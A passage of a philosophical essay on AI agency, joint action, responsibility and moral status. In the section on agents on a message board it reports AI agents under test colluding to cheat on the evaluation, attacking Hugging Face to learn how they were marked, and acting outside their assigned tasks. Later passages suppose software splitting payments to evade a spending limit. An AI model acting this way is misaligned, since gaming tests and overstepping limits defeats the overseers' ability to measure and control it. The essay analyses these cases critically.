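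The line between means and ends is also hard to draw. If the lecturer asks for a good conference, and the software decides that a good conference leaves time for questions, it has chosen a means to her end and also helped to settle what that end is. A human assistant does much the same.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, discuss a middle category between using a tool and dealing with someone socially. They consider whether future language models might be "junior participants" in joint actions with us. We already accept something like this when a father bakes a cake with a two-year-old. He chooses the recipe and measures the flour, but they still bake it together. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, also prefer to allow for degrees of asymmetrical sociality.

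In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, Franda and Sansò (2025) object to the comparison with children. A two-year-old lacks many intellectual abilities, but unlike chatbots and automated trading systems, she has emotions, which help her connect with other people. Franda and Sansò therefore explore the view that these systems are non-social agents, which act with a purpose but can't enter into genuine social relations.

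Emotions help with baking. The child's delight keeps her stirring, and when her father looks worried she stops reaching for the oven. But something without emotions might achieve the same effects in another way. If Franda and Sansò mean that the child has to feel delight, regardless of what it leads her to do, then, like defenders of the strict view, they need to explain why acting jointly requires a feeling. Their argument seems stronger as an explanation of why people enjoy baking with a child.

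The idea of a non-social agent also conflicts with the claim that agency requires the capacity to cooperate, because such an agent could act with a purpose while lacking any capacity for social relations. Other philosophers think a machine could take part in a collective action without having any intentions, so long as it could anticipate what others would do and coordinate with them. If both cases are possible, we can't tell whether something can take part in a joint action from whether it acts intentionally, or the other way round.

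### Asking the captain

Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025) that working with AI can reduce a person's own agency. They start from Anscombe's idea that when we act intentionally, we know what we are doing and why without watching ourselves. A man drawing a robot, for example, knows why he is moving his pencil. But if he has an AI tool draw the robot's arm, he may be able to explain the shading only by saying that the tool did it that way.

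People who work together often can't fully explain what they are doing either. In a storm, a sailor may haul on a rope without knowing the captain's plan. Zhang and Varshney draw on the philosopher Ben Laurence, who holds that someone suitably placed must know what the group is trying to do, and that the other members can defer to that person. The sailor can say "Ask the captain", and his action still makes sense as part of what the crew is doing.

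Zhang and Varshney argue that we can't defer to an AI system in this way because it isn't conscious. They think it therefore can't exchange reasons, and that any explanation it gives is only simulated. They also follow Sebastian Rödl in thinking that acting together requires each party to be aware of the other's awareness of what they are doing.

But the sailor's question can still have an answer when there is no captain to talk to. If the captain leaves written orders and a wave then sweeps him overboard, the crew can keep sailing the ship together and learn from the orders why they are heading north. They can no longer argue with him, but they still know what they are doing. The orders express a conscious person's reasons, whereas nobody ever had the software's reasons, but that difference concerns where the reasons came from. The crew would know as much about their course if a reliable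 program had plotted it and explained why.

It matters more to the lecturer that the explanation is true. Suppose she asks why the conference system has moved a session, and it says that a speaker's flight was cancelled. If that is the real reason, she knows why her programme has changed and can explain it to others. If the system moved the session by mistake and invented the reason afterwards, as people also do, she doesn't know why the programme changed, however sensible the explanation sounds. She can check by testing whether the system would have left the session alone if the flight had been on time.

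Zhang and Varshney mention research by Tschopp and colleagues suggesting that people often relate to AI systems as they do to others in a hierarchy. People in a hierarchy can still act jointly, as a captain and crew do. But the hierarchy may make partnership less likely, because someone used to giving orders may not expect to owe anything in return.

### Taking advantage of a willing partner

Joint action also requires people to be willing to do their part. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI agent. The games were four classic social dilemmas and a new game called Reciprocity.

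In a social dilemma, what is best for one player can conflict with what is best for both. Suppose each of two players gets £7 if both cooperate and £3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets £10. A player may refuse to cooperate because she fears getting nothing or because she hopes to get £10. To tell which, we need to know what she expects the other player to do.

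The NOMIS Foundation's notice about the study, *Ophelia Deroy*, reports that participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but returned its cooperation less than a person's and exploited it more. So they weren't mainly protecting themselves from a machine they distrusted. In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU Munich, Deroy, the study's senior author, suggests that we use a robot for our own ends once we realise it will cooperate whatever we do. She worries that self-driving cars will cause traffic jams if drivers never let them in.

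Defenders of the strict view distinguish trusting a person, which involves believing in her good will, from relying on a machine to work. The participants seem to have relied on the AI without feeling that they owed it anything, whereas the lecturer would feel differently about cheating the caterer. The participants' attitude may have been reasonable, since a machine that has no use for £7 isn't worse off without it.

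This readiness to exploit cooperative machines isn't universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had people in the United States and Japan play two classic games of this kind. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while the Japanese cooperated equally with both. The comparison is between kinds of partner, so it doesn't show that the Japanese were more generous overall. But the difference between the countries does suggest that part of the obstacle to partnership may lie in habits that people could change.

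People also respond to details unrelated to what a machine can do. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found that when AI systems have gender labels, people show gender biases towards them similar to those they show towards humans. How someone treats an artificial partner is therefore poor evidence of what that partner is.

These games are also rather unlike painting a house together, because neither player has to fit their plan to the other's or help carry it out. Each just chooses a move. The games measure whether people will give up something for another party, which a good partner must sometimes do, but someone could cooperate in every game without sharing an intention with anyone.

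Partners also need to judge who is responsible when a joint effort fails. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models from three companies to assign responsibility to collaborators, and compared the answers with seven models of how people make these judgments. People consider how hard each collaborator tried and how hard they could have tried. The language models mainly considered force, which is strength multiplied by effort.

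Suppose two people fail to lift a box. One uses 30 per cent of a strength of 10, and the other uses 75 per cent of a strength of 4. Both exert a force of 3, so someone who looks only at force will hold them equally responsible. Most of us would blame the stronger one, who tried less hard. Xiang and colleagues found that the language models judged differently from people when the collaborators failed rather than when they succeeded. Failures matter most for complaints, and a system that judged this way might be a competent helper and still blame the wrong partner.

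### The agents on the message board

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents worked together although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages and began looking together for a way to cheat on the test.

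Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was marked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The three investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices.

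Many of the 700 agents were copies of the same model, and copies given similar information are likely to reach similar conclusions, so this doesn't show that each agent decided independently to join. But they weren't a single agent, at least by Rovane's standard, because they didn't settle everything in one deliberation. They disagreed, got in one another's way, and sometimes suspected one another of bad faith. At least one refused to join because it judged that another agent's actions were malicious.

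The undertaking could still be joint even though it was wrong, just as burglars can carry a safe together. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the others' research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

One could explain all this as agents pursuing their own goals in parallel. Each agent was trying to pass its own test, and a method that worked for one might work for the others. People escaping a burning building also shout to one another and try different doors, though each may care only about getting out.

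But some agents did things that are hard to explain in this way. Several believed they could no longer pass, and then ran risky experiments so that others could learn from the results. They also assigned tasks to one another, asked others to wait, and allowed time for objections. This is close to what Bratman requires for joint action, since the agents openly made their plans fit together and helped one another. But he also requires each agent to intend that the result come about partly through the others' intentions, which is harder to show.

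An agent responsible for a piece of shared work once stopped answering, and the work disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but only the missing agent was supposed to make changes. The teammate considered whether breaking this rule was worse than leaving the work undone, checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it replaced the missing work with its copy. The missing agent later came back and thanked it.

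Other attempts to consult were less impressive. One agent announced a more serious step and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, but it waited only about forty seconds, which gave nobody a real chance to object.

All these agents had been working alone until they found one another. More than fifty of them were on the board within a few hours of the first message, so they already had whatever abilities they used there, much as the hermit could share the cooking with the lost walker after thirty years on her own. This is compatible with the claim that agency requires the ability to cooperate but doesn't support it, because we can't tell whether they needed that ability for their work alone.

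The evidence also has limits. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI systems that often made mistakes. The transcripts include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. This is useful evidence of what led to an action, but an agent's stated reason may not be why it acted.

### Would it warn its partners?

Levesque and colleagues' convoy example suggests a more demanding test. A driver who privately discovers that the journey is pointless still has to tell the other driver. An agent did something similar towards the end of the July incident. It found that the access it had been using no longer worked, considered whether to tell the others, decided that it should, and posted that this line of work was dead. Its own part in that work was over, so it had nothing to gain there by posting, but others might have wasted time on it.

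We don't know that the agent posted this *because* it had agreed to do something with the others. It may just have been helpful, like a stranger who tells you that the shop you're walking to has closed. The stranger hasn't agreed to do anything with you, and you'd have no right to complain if he had said nothing.

Another case comes closer to commitment. An agent promised to run an experiment for the group, even though doing so would almost certainly make it fail its own task, and then tried to delay. A second agent told it to honour its commitment. The first wrote that fairness was a reason to go ahead and appears to have decided to keep its word, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did.

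Here one agent held another to its promise, which is what interests Gilbert. But it also argued that the agent that made the promise had nothing left to lose, and that the result would help hundreds of others. If those arguments alone would have been enough, the promise made no difference. We would have to see what the agent did when keeping its promise helped somebody a little but left it worse off, and compare this with a case in which it had made no promise.

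A third agent suggested a risky experiment that several others then tried. When its turn came, the agent decided that the danger to its task outweighed what the others would learn, and dropped out. This doesn't show that the agent wasn't committed, because a committed partner may also have good reasons to withdraw. It matters more whether anyone was counting on the agent, and whether it told them it was dropping out.

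Researchers could separate the possible explanations by changing who has agreed to what.

| What happens | An agent pursuing only its own goal | A generally helpful agent | An agent committed to its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agreed to do a part, others rely on it, and it wants to leave | Leaves without a word | Warns them | Warns them, or asks them to release it |
| It agreed to nothing, but its news would help others | Says nothing | Tells them | Owes them nothing |
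| Someone who agreed to help it doesn't | Looks for help elsewhere | Looks for help elsewhere | Complains |
| Someone who never agreed to help it doesn't | Looks for help elsewhere | Looks for help elsewhere | Has no complaint |

The first row can't distinguish commitment from helpfulness, because both lead to a warning. Comparing the last two rows reveals more. If an agent complains only about those who agreed to help, their agreement matters to it, not just the loss of their help. The researchers should also make sure the agents won't meet again. Otherwise, an agent that cares only about its own goals may keep its word to protect its reputation, just as a bonobo may take polite leave of a partner to avoid trouble.

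An agent that disappears without warning may not have chosen to abandon its partners. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them shut them down. Testing whether they would have warned their partners would have required letting them choose to leave and giving them time to say so.

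## What follows for a system that acts but cannot be a partner?

Suppose researchers run tests like these on the conference system and find that it plans, notices its mistakes and tries another method when one fails. It then counts as an agent on a functional account. But suppose they also find that agreements make no difference to it. It drops a promise as soon as something else serves its goal better, and it doesn't complain when somebody breaks a promise to it. On a social account, it isn't an agent of the fullest kind, and it can't be anybody's partner.

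The lecturer may not care what we call the system until something goes wrong. A speaker who uses a wheelchair is due to talk on Friday in the lecturer's only room with step-free access. On Thursday night the system swaps that room with another talk's because the other talk has attracted more people, even though the speaker's access form is in its records. When the speaker arrives, her audience is waiting up two flights of stairs.

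### Can the software do wrong?

If someone is hurt slipping on an icy pavement, the ice has caused the injury but hasn't done anything wrong. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, uses this case to argue that a moral agent must be an agent, with states such as beliefs and intentions. To do wrong, it must also have moral concepts. We don't accuse a lion of wronging a gazelle, because the lion has no idea that killing is wrong. A child who punches a classmate does have some idea, and we say that the punch was wrong. To be *responsible* for a wrong, an agent must also respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and understand why they matter.

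| | Does it act? | Can it do wrong? | Is it responsible for the wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice on a pavement | No | No | No |
| Lion killing a gazelle | Yes | No | No |
| Child punching a classmate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One might object that the child is just a little responsible. Semler answers that we already separate wrongdoing from responsibility in single cases. If someone forces a man to steal his colleague's dog, the theft is still wrong, though we don't hold the man responsible. There could then be agents who act wrongly but are never responsible for it.

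Whether the conference system belongs with the lion or the child depends on what it understood when it swapped the rooms. It belongs with the lion if it only counted attendees, and with the child if it could tell that the swap was unfair to the speaker and made it anyway. It can hardly belong with the adult, because promises mean nothing to it and it therefore lacks a good deal of moral understanding.

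Semler took a harsher view of existing AI systems in January 2025, holding that they have no mental states and so don't act at all, which puts them in the same category as the ice. Here we assume that the functional theorist is right and that something in the system plays the role of beliefs and intentions.

Suppose a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it wanders off with the money. Semler says the giraffe has done nothing wrong, but the manager has, and is responsible for it. If someone gave a child the job of distributing welfare benefits and the child did it unfairly, there would be two wrongs. That person would be responsible for giving the child the job, but nobody would be responsible for the unfair distribution. So, oddly, engineers who gave the conference system a sense of fairness, but not the ability to answer for how it used that sense, would create a responsibility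 gap that wasn't there before.

### Who owes the speaker an apology?

In March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software detected her six seconds before impact but reclassified her several times. It was also designed to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who wasn't paying enough attention.

Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, uses the crash to argue that action in such teams doesn't belong to any single member. Engineers, safety operators and state regulators all had a part in the crash. Any self-driving car also depends on people who label its training pictures and road crews who keep the lane markings readable. If we blame only the person nearest the brake, the others have little reason to change what they do.

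*Behind the Paper*, an author's account of a 2026 article on human–AI "co-agency", similarly argues that to find out who is responsible, we have to look at the whole arrangement, including who or what takes the initiative, how much the system may decide, and who supervises it.

Neither proposal gives the machine a share of the responsibility, though. Parks attributes the action to people and machines together, but wants a person or an institution to be answerable for every act that affects someone's life, and able to explain it, apologise and make amends. Logs of what the system decided would help, because without them the person who has to explain may not know what happened.

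One could go further and give the software some of the responsibility. The lecturer was asleep when it swapped the rooms and had no reason to expect it to. The manufacturer had never heard of her conference. If we hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control, the lecturer and the manufacturer may have very little to answer for, but the software had the access form and made the choice.

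But blaming this system would do almost nothing that we want blame to do. It can't understand why the speaker is upset, so an apology it wrote would do nothing for her. And even if the software did something wrong, the lecturer and the manufacturer may owe the speaker just as much as before, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them.

People can have a duty to put things right even when they don't deserve much blame. If your dog has never hurt anyone and one day bites the postman, you may not be to blame, but you should still pay for his torn trousers, because you chose to keep a dog. Likewise, even if the lecturer wasn't careless, she can apologise, move the talk back and pay for a second journey if the speaker has missed the slot. It seems right for people to keep the whole of this duty, at least while the system has nothing to pay with and doesn't understand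 what the payment is for.

Semler thinks people should make some decisions themselves, however reliable the software is. When a manager fires someone unfairly, the manager has wronged the employee. If a program that can't act makes the decision, the outcome is still bad, but the program hasn't wronged anyone, though whoever installed it may have. This argument doesn't apply directly to our system, since we have assumed that it acts. But the speaker has much the same complaint, because she has nobody to argue with about why her talk mattered less than a larger audience, whether the software acted or merely behaved.

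Semler allows exceptions when little is at stake for the person affected, or when that person is content to let a machine decide. An AI-assisted calendar is Semler's example of harmless delegation, and most of the conference timetable could be delegated just as harmlessly. The lecturer could let the software move coffee breaks freely but require it to get her approval before changing anything connected with an access form.

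### Responsible, but not an equal

A system could also fail a social account because it isn't conscious. Semler imagines future systems that lack consciousness but understand morality as well as we do and respond to moral reasons. Semler thinks they would be responsible for what they did, but that we still shouldn't treat them as interchangeable with people.

Suppose a customer asks a mechanic to repair her car ahead of the others because she has a sick cat at home. The mechanic has to weigh this against what the other customers deserve. It doesn't seem to matter whether the mechanic is human, as long as the decision takes everything relevant into account. Now suppose a commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on an operation that may kill her. Here it does seem to matter whether the commander is human, because the unit depends on a feeling of solidarity that an unconscious commander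 couldn't share, and because we expect a commander to feel the weight of the decision afterwards.

Ruth and Sam's surveyor is like the mechanic, so a machine of this kind might replace him. But Semler also thinks our relationship with it would be deeply unequal, because it could wrong us by breaking a promise or reading our letters, while we couldn't wrong it. We could reprogram it, destroy it, or even punish it for things it hadn't done, if this had good results. On that view we could hold the system to its part, but it would matter to us only as a means, so it would meet only half of what partnership requires.

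This inequality depends on the view that only conscious beings matter morally for their own sake, which Semler assumes without defending. If that view is wrong, we might owe something to a system that feels nothing.

### Mattering without cooperating

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, "robustly agentic", or both. Long, Sebo and colleagues think that robust agency might be enough for moral status even without consciousness. They distinguish three levels of it. An intentional agent pursues its goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject these, and a rational agent can assess whether they are justified. Intentional agency might be enough for moral status because desires can be satisfied or frustrated. Rational agency might matter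 because those who can weigh reasons can take part in something like a social contract. They therefore ask AI companies to start assessing their systems for both consciousness and robust agency, and to prepare policies in case they find either.

The moral status of newborn babies and animals can't come from an ability to cooperate. A social theorist might reply that we owe nothing to those who can't keep agreements with us, but that would deny moral status to babies and most animals as well as to the conference system. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that a bear that takes food from campers isn't to blame, but it would be wrong to torture the bear for fun.

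If *agency* required the capacity to cooperate, the baby, the bear and the software would all fail to be agents. The baby and the bear would still matter morally, because they can suffer. But Long, Sebo and colleagues suggest that a system that feels nothing might matter because it is an agent, and that reason would no longer apply. Its defenders could reword their case to appeal to its desires, since if frustrated desires matter, they matter whether or not we call the one who has them an agent. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists desire-based theories separately from agency-based ones, among several views on which an AI system could have moral status without consciousness.

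Formosa and colleagues think that a being must be conscious to be wronged. They doubt that current systems have even basic agency, but suggest that a future system might deliberate about right and wrong in a limited way without being conscious. It would be a moral agent of a sort, but nobody could wrong it, whereas philosophers have mostly supposed that every moral agent also has a claim to be treated well. Formosa and colleagues don't think a being must feel pleasure or pain to be wronged. A being like one of *Star Trek*'s Vulcans, with no good or bad feelings, could still be aware that something had gone against his interests.

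*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes the sentientist view that an AI system has moral status if and only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a forum post, objects on similar grounds that welfare requires outcomes to be better or worse *for* somebody, which is hard to make sense of if nobody experiences the frustration.

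The disagreement is about whether a frustrated desire can matter when nobody feels the frustration. Suppose the hermit wants her hut to go on sheltering walkers after her death, and her heir burns it down for the insurance money. Many people would say that he has wronged her even though she never finds out, which suggests that it can. A sentientist can answer that the hermit's wish counts only because she once felt her care for the hut. The example can't settle the disagreement, because that would take a clear case of a desire that never involved any feeling, and nobody has one unless AI systems provide it.

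*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that minimal agency doesn't necessarily confer moral status, and hardly anyone thinks we wrong bacteria by killing them. So meeting a functional account of agency can make a system matter morally only if the account is demanding, and even then the system may also need to be conscious. We can't assume that machines will never be conscious. In a 2020 survey cited in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting consciousness in future AI systems, and 22 per cent rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it.

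The ability to cooperate does matter for a higher status, that of a person in the philosopher John Rawls's political sense. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that a system that felt nothing could still have this status. It would need a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what is worth pursuing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that neither capacity requires feeling, though no current system has them. A person can make claims on others in its own right, and isn't only something whose suffering we should avoid. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that pigs gain little from being widely recognized as sentient.

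For Rawls, a sense of justice includes being willing to abide by fair terms of cooperation. The conference system that drops its promises lacks this willingness, however well it plans. It could therefore fail to qualify as a person, which seems a reasonable consequence of being unable to cooperate. But it wouldn't follow that we may do whatever we like to it.

### If relations come first

All these views require us to find out what a system is like before we can know how to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) reject this requirement in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*. They object that criteria such as rationality and sentience have tended to exclude animals and marginalised groups, as well as AI. On Coeckelbergh's account, moral status grows through social practices. People do seem to consider more than consciousness when they judge machines. In an experiment by Ladak and colleagues,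 described in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), 1,163 participants gave more moral consideration to AI systems that had bodies, helped others, made their own decisions and expressed emotions.

This approach could give moral status to a system that can't be a partner, if people came to live with it in the right way. But the system's status would then depend on luck. Two copies of the same software could differ in status because a family had grown fond of one, while the other scheduled deliveries in a warehouse. The same reasoning would be alarming if applied to a baby whom nobody had taken in. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to include more beings than the old criteria did, but a community can still exclude a being by refusing to form relations with it, just as it could by refusing to notice its properties.

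Semler adds that we rely on appearances with other people because we already know that they are conscious. We can't do the same with machines, because we don't know whether they are conscious. Some users of Replika, a chatbot marketed as a friend, say they love it. Their feelings may be sincere, but people also sincerely love film stars they have never met.

Metz (2012) offers a relational view that avoids the problem of the abandoned baby. Drawing on moral ideas from sub-Saharan Africa, he argues that a being's moral status increases with its *capacity* to be part of a communal relationship with us. The baby has this capacity even if nobody has taken her in, and she doesn't have to do her share, because a being can take part in such a relationship by helping others or by being included and helped by them. Metz (2017) uses this view to derive duties that we owe directly to animals.

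A dog and a conference system may both be unable to keep an agreement, but we can help the dog for its own sake. We can help the conference system for its own sake only if things can go better or worse for it. So although Metz's view starts from relationships, it leads back to the question that divides Long, Sebo and colleagues from Formosa and colleagues. But it does show that someone can think moral status is thoroughly social without requiring everyone who has it to be a partner.

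### What the title can't change

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call current AI systems "autonomous" only in the sense that these systems can choose among actions, adjust their plans to feedback and pursue goals without continuous human guidance. They report that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found serious vulnerabilities in all the major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. In almost every case, people had only asked it to look for a vulnerability. Because of these abilities, Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public.

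Proof that Mythos Preview wasn't an agent would have given Anthropic no reason to change its mind. If software shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients are in the same danger whether the software acted or only went through a series of states. What the software can do depends on its functional capacities, such as how well it plans, what tools it has, and whether it finds another route when someone blocks the first.

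Refusing to call such a system an agent could even make people less careful. Suppose the lecturer reasons that her software can't be trying to get round her spending limit because it isn't an agent, and she stops checking the account. If the software does pursue goals flexibly, it may split a large payment into several small ones to get round the limit. She would have done better to ask how it behaves when the limit blocks its goal.

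Because the conference system cannot be a partner, its promise to stay within budget gives the lecturer no assurance, unlike the caterer's, so she needs a limit at the bank that the software can't change. But the ability to cooperate doesn't by itself make a system safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 helped one another considerably.

### Is it only a quarrel about a word?

The functional theorist says that the system acts, and the social theorist says that it can't answer for what it does. Both can be right, so they may seem to disagree only about whether to call the system an "agent".

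They could settle this by using two concepts, one for whatever pursues goals flexibly and another for those who can undertake things and answer for them. The octopus falls under the first concept and the hermit under both. If Velasquez is right that corporations don't act, the catering company may fall only under the second. Semler does something similar with "moral agent". We can say that a child is capable of wrongdoing but not yet responsible for it, instead of arguing about whether she is a moral agent.

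A social theorist can reply that the two concepts aren't equally important. When we ask whether the stranger at the door is an agent, in any sense we ordinarily care about, we want to know whether we can blame him, accept his promises and trust him. Only the second concept covers these questions. The first is about how a complicated thing works, and using the same word for it leads people to expect the rest. Semler, who has a related worry about engineers trying to build machines that behave *as if* they were moral agents, suggests calling the machines "moral agents*", with an asterisk, so that nobody thinks they can do wrong or bear responsibility. A company that advertises its software as an agent may likewise gain trust that the software can't live up to.

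This is a good reason to be careful with labels, but it doesn't make the first concept less useful. Anyone who has to keep software out of a hospital's computers needs it. We also need it to assign blame, because before we blame a man for knocking over a vase, we want to know whether he did it or somebody pushed him into it.

Blame, promises and trust don't always go together either. The catering company can owe the lecturer lunch without feeling guilt. A ten-year-old can keep a promise to feed the neighbour's cat even though no one would yet hold her fully responsible for much. The customer trusts the mechanic to weigh her request fairly, while the soldier needs to trust that the commander would mind losing her. The second concept may therefore have to be divided again, and a machine might meet some parts of it but not others.

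We can test how much of the dispute is verbal by dropping the word "agent" and seeing which disagreements remain. Semler and Hattiangadi would still deny that language models have beliefs or intentions, and functional theorists who think the models have them would still disagree. Brandom's followers would still claim that nobody can weigh reasons without being able to answer to others for them, and anyone impressed by the example of the lifelong Crusoe would still doubt it. Sentientists would still deny that an unfelt desire can matter. Dropping the word would mainly end arguments between people who already agree on what the conference system can and can't do, and on what anyone owes to it or to the speaker at the bottom of the stairs.
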